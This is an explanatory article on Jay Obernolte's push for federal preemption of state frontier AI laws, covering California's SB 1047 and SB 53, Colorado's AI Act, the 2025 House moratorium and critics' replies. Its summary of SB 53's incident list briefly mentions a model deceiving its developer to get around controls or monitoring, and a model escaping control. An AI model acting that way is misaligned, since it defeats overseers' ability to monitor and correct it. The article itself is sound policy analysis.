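# Jay Obernolte on California's SB 1047, SB 53 and other state frontier AI laws

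## The three state laws and Obernolte's part in the debate

Since 2024, American lawmakers have disagreed about whether the states or Congress should regulate the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, leads an effort in the House of Representatives for a federal AI law that would override some state laws. Two California bills are central to the debate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. Colorado's AI Act is often discussed alongside them, but it addresses discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

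### Obernolte's background and offices

Obernolte worked in technology before he entered politics. His congressional office's *Technology* page describes him as a computer engineer and video game developer with a graduate degree in AI. He sat in the California State Assembly from 2014 to 2020 and has been in Congress since January 2021. In 2024, he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the House's bipartisan task force on AI. In the current Congress, which ends in January 2027, he chairs the Research and Technology Subcommittee of the House science committee. He has also written two federal proposals with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat: the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026, and the narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced that July.

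Obernolte narrowly won re-election to the next Congress. The Associated Press did not call his race until November 16, 2026, almost two weeks after election day. Miller (2026) described the result as unexpectedly close in *5 races that changed the face of California’s congressional delegation*. Obernolte will be one of four Republicans in California's 52-member delegation.

### Frontier models, preemption, and development and use

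Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define them by the amount of computing power used in training, when a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers by running large amounts of data through it. Computing power is only a rough measure of capability, but a company can measure it and can usually estimate it before training begins.

Preemption is the rule that a valid federal law displaces state law on the same matter, to the extent Congress intends. Congress can preempt every state law on a subject or only those on one point. For example, federal law bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California may do so if the federal government grants it a waiver. In 2025 President Trump signed three resolutions of Congress that overturned federal approvals for California's vehicle rules, and Obernolte publicly welcomed the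 resolutions.

AI laws can regulate how a company develops a model or what people and firms do with it. For example, a law requiring an AI company to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks regulates development, while one requiring an employer to tell a rejected applicant what part software played in the decision regulates use. Some statutes, including Colorado's, regulate both.

### SB 1047: the bill Newsom vetoed

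State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models whose training both took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also applied to companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could have changed the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

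The bill addressed "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

Most of the duties would have begun before training. A developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. A shutdown would have covered training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running. The developer would also have needed a written safety and security protocol that explained how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. It would have had to publish a redacted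 version and show the full one to the state Attorney General on request.

Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or help to cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. Beyond these procedures, the bill forbade the developer to release the model, or to use it for anything other than training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

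From January 1, 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year and a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General, and they could not have punished employees who gave the authorities evidence of a violation or an unreasonable risk. Companies that run large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

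The Attorney General could have sued for damages, punitive damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. Much of a developer's liability depended on whether it had taken reasonable care. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similar models. In principle, a careful developer could have avoided liability even if its model later contributed to a disaster.

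The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing. Opposition grew over the summer. The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

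Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would cover the largest models even when they were used for basic functions, and would miss smaller, specialised models that might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

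Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that California has no role in regulating AI risks that touch on national security. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote in his veto message, especially if Congress did not act. The veto is therefore weak evidence for the position that states should leave AI regulation to Congress, even though it blocked the bill that critics of state regulation most disliked.

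### SB 53: the law Newsom signed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September staff analysis, calls the bill much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Legislators amended the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

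Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Newsom had complained about computing thresholds, but he signed SB 53, which uses the same one as SB 1047. The law drops SB 1047's $100 million cost test and instead distinguishes "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million, from other frontier developers. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risks and may need further legislation, and it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

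The main duty falls on the large developers, which must each publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased models from theft, and handle risks from models used only internally. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

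Under SB 53, a company sets the standard for its own framework, deciding which risks are acceptable and what to do about them. Once it publishes the framework, it is legally required to follow it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. With each new model, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report, and large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments. The law does not require a shutdown capability or an audit, and it does not ban the release of a dangerous model.

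A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Most of the incidents on the law's list involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

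The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents, a smaller group than SB 1047 would have covered. These employees can report dangers or violations to the Attorney General or federal authorities without retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Other violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million each, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that missed the 15-day deadline could not be fined under it.

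SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal standard in place of California's for incident reporting, but not for the published frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. Meeting that standard counts as complying with California's reporting requirements, and falling short of it violates California law. A separate clause provides that the act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and SB 1047 contained a similar clause. SB 53 also preempts city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

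The votes on SB 53 were less divided than those on SB 1047. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0. The Assembly passed the final bill 59 to 7 on September 12, 2025, and the Senate approved it 29 to 8 the next day, according to the roll calls in PolicyRisk's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) described California as the first state to regulate frontier developers directly.

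### Colorado's AI Act: a law on discrimination

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, covered "high-risk" systems, which Orrick's *Colorado enacts consumer protections for artificial intelligence* (2024) describes as those that make consequential decisions in areas such as education, employment, lending, housing and insurance. It had no computing threshold and did not deal with catastrophic risk. A simple program that ranked job applicants could fall under it, but a frontier model would not unless someone used it for such decisions.

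The act required both the companies that build high-risk systems (developers) and those that use them (deployers) to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A bank that scored loan applications with software it had bought would have been a deployer, and the software company a developer, each with its own obligations. The act therefore mainly regulated use but also covered development. The state Attorney General was to enforce it under Colorado's consumer protection law.

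None of this took effect. The act was due to start on February 1, 2026, but legislators could not agree on changes during 2025. In a special session that August, they postponed it to June 30, 2026, as Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) confirms. Elon Musk's AI company xAI then sued to block the law. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department objected that the act required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in outcome between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. In April 2026, a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's Attorney General. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called the intervention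 the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state power over AI.

The legislature replaced the act a few weeks later. Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The new law drops the "high-risk" category and regulates technology that materially influences consequential decisions about individuals. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bank in the example above would have to tell customers that it uses such a tool. If it turned someone down, it would have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played, and the customer could ask the bank to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision. The software company would have to give the bank technical documentation, including the tool's known limitations. Until 2030, the Attorney General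 must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible.

These duties begin on January 1, 2027. In late November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) was still advising companies in *A view from DC* on how to prepare for that date. The Attorney General's office had issued revised draft rules on October 6, keeping the January start but promising to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The lawsuit could also return. The Denver Gazette reported that xAI had agreed to seek an injunction within 28 days of the final rules, whether these implement the 2024 act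 or a law that replaces it.

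## Obernolte's case for Congress to act first

Obernolte's objection to state laws on advanced AI is mostly about who should write the rules. He has said much less in public about the requirements for companies in SB 1047, SB 53 or Colorado's act.

### What he has said about each law

In October 2024, the law firm Covington listed Obernolte among the members of Congress who had asked Newsom to reject SB 1047. His reasons are poorly documented. He did not sign the August 15, 2024 letter in which eight California Democrats led by Zoe Lofgren criticised the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* names all eight and quotes their complaint that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy". Obernolte may have agreed with them, but the letter is not evidence of his views.

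The closest he came to commenting on SB 1047 was after the veto, in a February 2025 interview for Route Fifty's *Lawmaker favors ‘issue by issue’ approach to AI regulation*. He said Wiener, whom he knew from the state legislature, had told him that he felt "obligated" to propose AI rules only because Congress had done so little. Obernolte took this as a sign that many state lawmakers think the subject belongs with Congress. Wiener's remark is second-hand, and it also explains why a state might go ahead without Congress, which had still not acted when Wiener wrote SB 53.

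There is even less on record from Obernolte about SB 53. A few weeks after Newsom signed it, Obernolte discussed the prospects for federal preemption with Gregory Allen in *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*, a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He discussed federal and state roles again in January 2026 in *Bridging Silicon Valley and Washington*, a podcast from the UCR School of Public Policy. The published summaries of the two conversations do not mention SB 53. In June 2026 Trahan's office, not Obernolte, mentioned California's frontier safety law in a document about the Great American AI Act, according to a news story on ArcaMax.

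He has said more about Colorado, each time citing Governor Polis. In the February 2025 interview, he pointed out that when Polis signed the state's AI Act, he said that it would need changes and that Congress should provide a "cohesive federal approach". Three months later the House Energy and Commerce Committee debated a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Obernolte cited Polis's support for the idea, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*.

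Polis's support was useful to Obernolte's case because Polis was a Democrat and had signed the country's first broad AI law. IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* (2025) quotes his spokesman as saying that a pause would give Congress the chance to create "a true 50-state solution to smart AI protections". But *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Polis wanted the pause to last two to four years. His support is good evidence that a governor can regret having to regulate AI alone, but weaker evidence for a ten-year ban. Obernolte did not use it to argue that Colorado's duties on lenders or employers were wrong in themselves.

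### Interstate commerce, the patchwork and "lanes"

Obernolte's argument starts from Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade between the states. At the State of the Net conference in February 2025, he called AI "very clearly an interstate commerce issue", according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws*. He concluded that national rules must take precedence over state ones. The premise is easy to accept for frontier models. A company trains a model once and sells access to it in every state, so one state's rule about training can affect customers in the other forty-nine. Congress may therefore legislate, but it is harder to say how far the law requires states to hold back while Congress does nothing.

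Obernolte also said at the conference that fifty sets of state rules would be "an enormous barrier to entry into innovation". Google has buildings full of lawyers to deal with them, he said, but two people in a garage trying to start the next Google do not. He used the same example at a hearing on May 21, 2025. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's official record, he said the matter was urgent because state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in the first five months of the year. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, an investment firm that backs startups, said at the same hearing that small companies would suffer most from state-by-state rules.

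When Obernolte spoke of companies dealing with "a thousand different State laws", he was counting bills, and legislatures reject or drop most bills. Many also dealt with matters remote from frontier models, such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI. The number therefore shows how interested the states had become rather than how many rules a startup must obey. The economic point does not depend on the number, because a company has to read a law to find out whether it is exempt, and the cost of doing this in many states is a larger share of a small firm's budget than of Google's.

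Critics often call state AI laws a "patchwork", and Darrell Issa, another California Republican, has used the phrase "patchwork of indecision". Obernolte objects to rules changing over time as well as differing between states. He told the May hearing that companies were making billion-dollar decisions on research and procurement, and could not do so if the rules changed "every time the winds of political fortune shift". In his view, only Congress could provide stable rules, and only a bipartisan law would last.

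Obernolte cites data privacy as evidence that delay is dangerous. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, and many states have written their own. At the February conference he said that Congress "absolutely cannot allow that to happen on AI". At the hearing he argued that the damage was hard to undo because the states had moved first, felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks", and had become the main opponents of a federal standard that would replace them. By this reasoning, a federal AI law becomes harder to pass the longer Congress waits.

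Others at the same hearing gave different accounts of why federal privacy bills had failed. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said Republican leaders had killed the most recent one under pressure from large technology companies (Hendrix 2025, *Transcript*). Gus Bilirakis, the Republican in the chair, replied that Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier one. Both accounts are compatible with Obernolte's, because state officials may have lobbied against bills that party leaders then stopped. But if the leaders were the main obstacle, keeping states from regulating AI would not by itself produce a federal law.

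Obernolte has acknowledged that Congress must offer something in return for preempting state laws. "We can't preempt something with nothing," he said in February 2025. A year later, at a policy summit held by the trade association Incompas, he said the federal government would "go first and define where the lanes are", according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). The federal government would decide what to preempt as interstate commerce, and the states could then "go innovate" in the rest.

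Obernolte cares more about Congress acting first than about exactly how federal and state governments divide responsibility. SB 53 has California regulate first, while leaving room for a federal standard on incident reporting if one appears. Under Obernolte's plan, a state would wait for Congress to decide whether it had a role at all. The plan could still allow a good deal of state regulation, but only after Congress acts, and he has said that few people are optimistic that it will.

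### Legal authority and technical expertise

Obernolte's argument about interstate commerce is that states are the wrong bodies to regulate AI because the Constitution gives that job to Congress. This is separate from the objection that state officials do not understand the technology, and it would apply just as much if every state legislator were an expert.

When he does talk about expertise, he is usually comparing specialised regulators with a single regulator for all AI. The risks of AI depend on where people use it, and he argued at a February 2025 event that the agencies in charge of each sector understand those settings, according to Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI* (2025). MeriTalk's *Obernolte* reports that he gave the Food and Drug Administration as an example in his Incompas speech, saying it had already issued thousands of permits for the use of AI. The agency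 has spent decades judging medical devices, so it can assess whether a new one works even if it contains AI.

Obernolte is not claiming that federal officials know more than state officials. Insurance, one of his own examples, is regulated mostly by states, whose regulators have the same kind of experience in their field. Nor does he say in these remarks that state legislators lack the technical knowledge to write AI laws, although he is the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI and might be expected to say so if he thought it.

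The case for sectoral regulators is also harder to apply to frontier models. SB 1047 and SB 53 deal with catastrophic risks from general-purpose models, and no sectoral agency is clearly responsible for such a model before anyone uses it. Obernolte's plan would partly address this by having Congress write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced models and currently has no statute of its own.

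### From "issue by issue" to a ten-year moratorium

Obernolte's position on preemption has changed more than his reasons for wanting it. The House task force he led with Lieu had twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, met 25 times in 2024 and published its report that December. Its members unanimously approved more than 80 recommendations, none of which called for a general ban on state AI laws. They advised Congress to study the federal and state rules that already affected AI and work out where it could preempt the states.

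The report's chapter on preemption gave reasons for and against it. A single federal rule can bring clarity and lower compliance costs. State laws can suit different populations, and Congress can learn from the results of states' different approaches. The chapter also noted that Congress could set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. According to Pallone's statement at the May 2025 hearing, the report advised Congress to be precise about definitions and scope if it did preempt state laws.

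Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, thought this too cautious. His main criticism, made on a Lawfare podcast, was that the report had not adequately addressed the patchwork of state rules.

In February 2025 Obernolte's position was still close to the report's. He told Route Fifty that he preferred to settle preemption "issue by issue" instead of talking about floors and ceilings, which he thought could themselves produce a patchwork. The risk is clearest with a floor, because if every state may add to a federal minimum, a national company still faces many different standards. He suggested that Congress take a particular question, such as the use of AI to set insurance rates, and decide whether it belonged to the states or to the federal government. He expected Congress to get some of these decisions wrong or find them too crude, and to correct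 them in later bills. He called this an "incremental approach" and said it suited a technology that was changing fast. That month he also told Axios that he wanted the House to set up a select committee on AI (*What we're hearing*, 2025).

The moratorium would have stopped every state and local government for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems." Laws that did not single out AI, such as general rules against fraud, would have stayed in force. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text on May 11, 2025, and said later that week that the language came from Obernolte and members of the task force.

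Thierer had suggested a similar "learning period" in May 2024, modeled on a 1998 law in which Congress temporarily restricted state taxes on internet access. But his pause would also have limited new federal mandates, while the House text applied only to states and localities.

The proposed suspension covered both the automated decisions regulated by Colorado's act and the models regulated by SB 53, which was still in the California legislature. California could have passed SB 53, but the Attorney General could not have enforced it until 2035. Obernolte had argued in February for dividing AI regulation between the federal government and the states, and in May he supported a text that would have suspended AI-specific state laws without first deciding which issues belonged to the states.

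He told the committee that "no one wants this to go on for ten years", and at the hearing a week later he said he would love to see the ban last "months, not years". The ban's length was meant to bring everyone to the negotiating table. He also insisted that AI needed regulation and that Congress had to "get its act together".

The moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority but which must deal with spending and revenue. Obernolte gave a budgetary reason for including it. The same bill set aside $500 million to bring commercial AI into the federal government, and he said it would be "nonsensical" to spend the money while state laws interfered with the project. Hendrix's report on the committee vote cites Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, who thought the committee was preparing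 a way around the Senate's ban on provisions unrelated to the budget. Both explanations could be true. State laws do affect companies that sell AI to federal agencies, but protecting federal purchasing would hardly require a ban on enforcing state rules for private landlords or employers.

A committee vote to remove the moratorium failed 24 to 29. The House then narrowed it slightly. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the revised text covered AI systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws with criminal penalties. The interstate commerce wording was closer to Obernolte's constitutional argument but would have excluded few commercial systems. The exemption would not have covered SB 53, which relies on civil penalties.

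The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, which Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) called an "overwhelming defeat". Republican senators who defended the rights of state legislatures, including Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, had spoken against the moratorium.

### His account of the moratorium in 2026

At the Incompas summit in February 2026, Obernolte called the moratorium "very misunderstood". He said it began as "a messaging amendment" that its sponsors did not expect even to get through committee. He was "flabbergasted" when the House passed it and not at all surprised when the Senate removed it. He said its purpose was to show that the federal government had to act first and define federal and state roles, and that it was never meant as a long-term solution.

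Obernolte's remarks from May 2025 partly support his 2026 account. He said then that the ban should be short and that it was important to "send the message" that everyone needed to negotiate. But he also said that the experience with privacy showed "why we need a moratorium", because states with their own AI laws would resist a federal one. Only a ban in force, rather than a message, would have kept states from building up their own systems while Congress deliberated. The text also did little to separate federal and state roles, beyond leaving general laws alone and, in its later version, exempting some criminal ones. His 2026 account therefore fairly describes how long he hoped the ban would last, but it makes the proposal sound more modest than it was.

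"I hope that we don't have to do a moratorium," he said at the summit. He now wanted Congress to pass federal rules and preemption together, "in the same piece of legislation". He wanted bipartisan support and, according to MeriTalk, a standalone bill rather than part of a budget package.

By then President Trump had taken up the cause, demanding in November 2025 "one Federal Standard" in place of "50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The following month he signed an executive order, Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, directing officials to review state AI laws and identify those that placed excessive burdens on developers. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so lasting preemption still depended on Congress.

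Obernolte praised the order's exemptions, which covered child safety, computing and data centre infrastructure, and state governments' own purchases of AI, and left room for other topics. He said the president had named things that "the states should be regulating, not the federal government", and he hoped this would reassure people that the states would keep a role. The named exemptions did not cover laws like SB 53, which address catastrophic risk from frontier models. Obernolte expected that members of Congress might disagree about which subjects to leave to the states.

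That June, he and Trahan proposed a discussion draft that would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years but let states regulate their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

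## How the laws' backers answer

Most backers of the state laws would also prefer a national law, but they disagree with Obernolte about what the states should do until Congress passes one. Scott Wiener mostly replied to other people who shared Obernolte's view. State attorneys general and House Democrats argued with Obernolte more directly, because they were attacking the moratorium he had helped write.

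### Wiener's case for not waiting

In 2024 Wiener said he would love "one unified, federal law" on AI safety but that Congress had not come close to passing one, according to KQED's *California lawmakers take on AI regulation with a host of bills*. He gave a fuller answer that August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, his reply to a letter from Zoe Lofgren opposing the bill. He wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". California had stepped in on data privacy, social media and net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike), and he thought it had a duty to do the same for AI.

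Obernolte also cites privacy, but he thinks state privacy laws made a federal one harder to pass. Wiener thinks Californians would have had no protection if their state had waited. The timing somewhat favours Wiener, because Congress had already failed to pass a comprehensive privacy law before California passed the first state one in 2018. State opposition may still have made a federal law harder to pass after that.

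Lofgren had also objected that the safety standards SB 1047 relied on did not yet exist. Wiener replied that the bill referred to federal guidance and industry practice, which could develop over time, and that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never act. He said the testing duties matched promises the largest companies had already made at the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He added that the $100 million threshold excluded startups. That threshold is the backers' main answer to the argument about two people in a garage, which Obernolte later made about state AI laws in general.

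In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, found it surprising that House Democrats who opposed the bill would try to obstruct a state while "mired in gridlock" over federal AI rules. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that AI developers still faced no binding restrictions because of Congress's "continuing paralysis".

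Wiener treated Congress's failure to act as a reason for California to legislate. Obernolte acknowledged that failure but treated it as a reason for Congress to hurry. In February 2025 he said the states were acting "to fill the void that we've left", Route Fifty reported.

### California's reach beyond its borders

Wiener answered a version of Obernolte's interstate commerce argument in October 2025, soon after Newsom signed SB 53. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discussed how far one state's AI law should affect the rest of the country on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor in Minnesota, thought states could reasonably regulate data centres or the use of AI in hiring. But he said the way a company builds a frontier model affects Minnesotans as much as Californians, and suggested that Congress exists to handle such questions. Obernolte's 2026 discussion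 draft divides the subject between the states and Congress in much the same way.

Wiener replied that SB 53 sets conditions for doing business in California and is meant to protect Californians, though it also affects people elsewhere. He accepted that Congress could regulate the whole field and bar states from adding their own rules, but called this power "theoretical" because Congress had not come close to using it. If he is right, a mistaken state law does limited damage, since Congress can replace it. Obernolte's account of privacy suggests that replacing it would be harder than Wiener implies.

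It is less clear whether the Constitution itself limits laws like SB 53. Under the dormant commerce clause doctrine, courts can strike down state laws that unduly burden interstate trade, even if Congress has not acted. Wiener allowed that such a limit might exist somewhere. Rozenshtein doubted that the doctrine restricted this kind of law much, though he said his co-host, Kevin Frazier, had disagreed with him.

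Wiener's answer is stronger on the legal question than on the question of representation. Texans may feel the effects of SB 53, but they cannot vote for the California legislature. The Hill's *‘We have no peers’* reports that Kevin Kiley, another California Republican, warned in September 2025 that his state could end up driving AI policy for the whole country. On the podcast, Wiener conceded that fifty sets of rules would not be ideal. He thought states should work together to make their laws consistent, and said it would be arrogant to expect the others to just copy California.

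Wiener criticized congressional Republicans in general at the February 2026 State of the Net conference in Washington, where Obernolte had made the interstate commerce argument a year earlier. Wiener called their approach "ham-handed" because such a broad ban would have blocked laws against deepfake revenge porn, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption*. This was only partly fair to the moratorium, since the version the House passed exempted state laws with criminal penalties. A state could still have prosecuted people under a criminal ban on such images, but it could not have enforced an AI-specific law that relied on civil penalties. Wiener's broader complaint was that it was "absurd" for Congress to do nothing and also forbid the states to act.

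Wiener said SB 53 would make a "good national standard", but not the only one, because AI was constantly changing. In effect, he was proposing a federal floor, which Obernolte distrusts, so Congress could adopt SB 53 word for word without settling the dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener also predicted California might bring back mandatory audits under its next governor. Wiener saw this as learning from experience, but it is also the kind of rule change that Obernolte says companies cannot plan around.

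### The letters against the moratorium

On May 16, 2025, forty attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to reject the moratorium. Phil Weiser of Colorado led the effort with colleagues from Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont. Weiser, who would have enforced Colorado's AI Act, disagreed with Governor Polis, whose support for the moratorium Obernolte often cited. Weiser said that "in an ideal world" Congress would lead on AI and that its failure to do so was forcing states to act. The Colorado Attorney General's office warned in *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress not to prohibit* (2025) that the ban would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level".

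Obernolte answered the attorneys general by pointing to the moratorium's exemption for general laws, such as those against deceptive business practices, and called their argument on this point "spurious", according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican*. He also said it was "not shocking" that states would object to losing some of their authority. At the House hearing on May 21, he told anyone who thought the moratorium overrode consumer protection law to read the bill.

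Obernolte was right that AI would not have gone entirely unregulated. An attorney general could still have sued a developer for deception if it lied to customers about its safety tests, but not if it published nothing about them. Only an AI-specific law such as SB 53 would have required it to publish anything, and the moratorium did not exempt such laws. Obernolte therefore corrected an exaggeration by the attorneys general but did not answer their complaint that states would lose AI-specific protections and get nothing in return.

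Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the hearing that general consumer law could not deal with every harm specific to AI, and that some harms, such as the death of a teenager who had become attached to a chatbot, cannot be undone. That reasoning applies with more force to the mass casualties that SB 53 addresses. Kak's example of Amazon, which had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa speakers and defended this as useful for developing AI, was weaker. Privacy Daily notes that federal authorities had pursued the company under a children's privacy law that does not single out AI.

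On May 20, Wiener and 34 other California legislators, including a few Republicans, sent their own letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. They copied every member of the state's delegation, including Obernolte. They acknowledged the "undesirability" of a patchwork and supported federal regulation of high-risk systems, but called a blanket ten-year ban "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional" (California Legislature, 2025).

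The legislators' practical objection was that the moratorium was too broad. Its definition of AI covered spell-checkers and robot vacuums as well as self-driving cars and chatbots that pose as doctors. They listed harms that it would have stopped states from addressing with new AI laws, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and chatbots that encouraged children to harm themselves. Nearly all of their examples concern uses of AI or consumer products. The letter is therefore good evidence that the moratorium was too broad, but it provides little evidence on whether California should regulate the development of frontier models.

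The constitutional objection relied on *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting. The Court held that Congress may displace state law by regulating private people and companies, but may not order state legislatures to refrain from legislating. The California legislators argued that the moratorium amounted to such an order because it contained no federal rules for AI companies.

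The argument is plausible but not conclusive. In the same decision, the Court accepted a law that bars states from regulating airline fares, because it gives airlines a federal right to operate free of such rules. A defender of the moratorium could have argued that it gave AI companies a similar right. No court had to decide, because the Senate removed the provision. The legislators also accepted much of Obernolte's premise, that Congress could use its power over commerce to regulate those who develop and use AI, and could thereby preempt state law.

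### Ten years and the incentive to negotiate

At the May 21 hearing, House Democrats raised their objections with Obernolte in person. Kathy Castor of Florida said that banning state regulation before writing a federal framework put "the cart before the horse". Frank Pallone, in a statement read by a colleague, said Congress should write rules for AI and then write a preemption clause that matches their scope. Lori Trahan, who a year later became Obernolte's partner on the discussion draft, agreed that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers. But she expected the ban to give Congress "another disincentive" to act, according to the transcript published by Hendrix.

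Obernolte's reply that nobody wanted the full ten years answers the charge that he wanted a decade without state rules, but not the objection that the text did not make the ban depend on any progress in Congress. If negotiations had failed, the ban would have continued unless Congress passed another law to end it.

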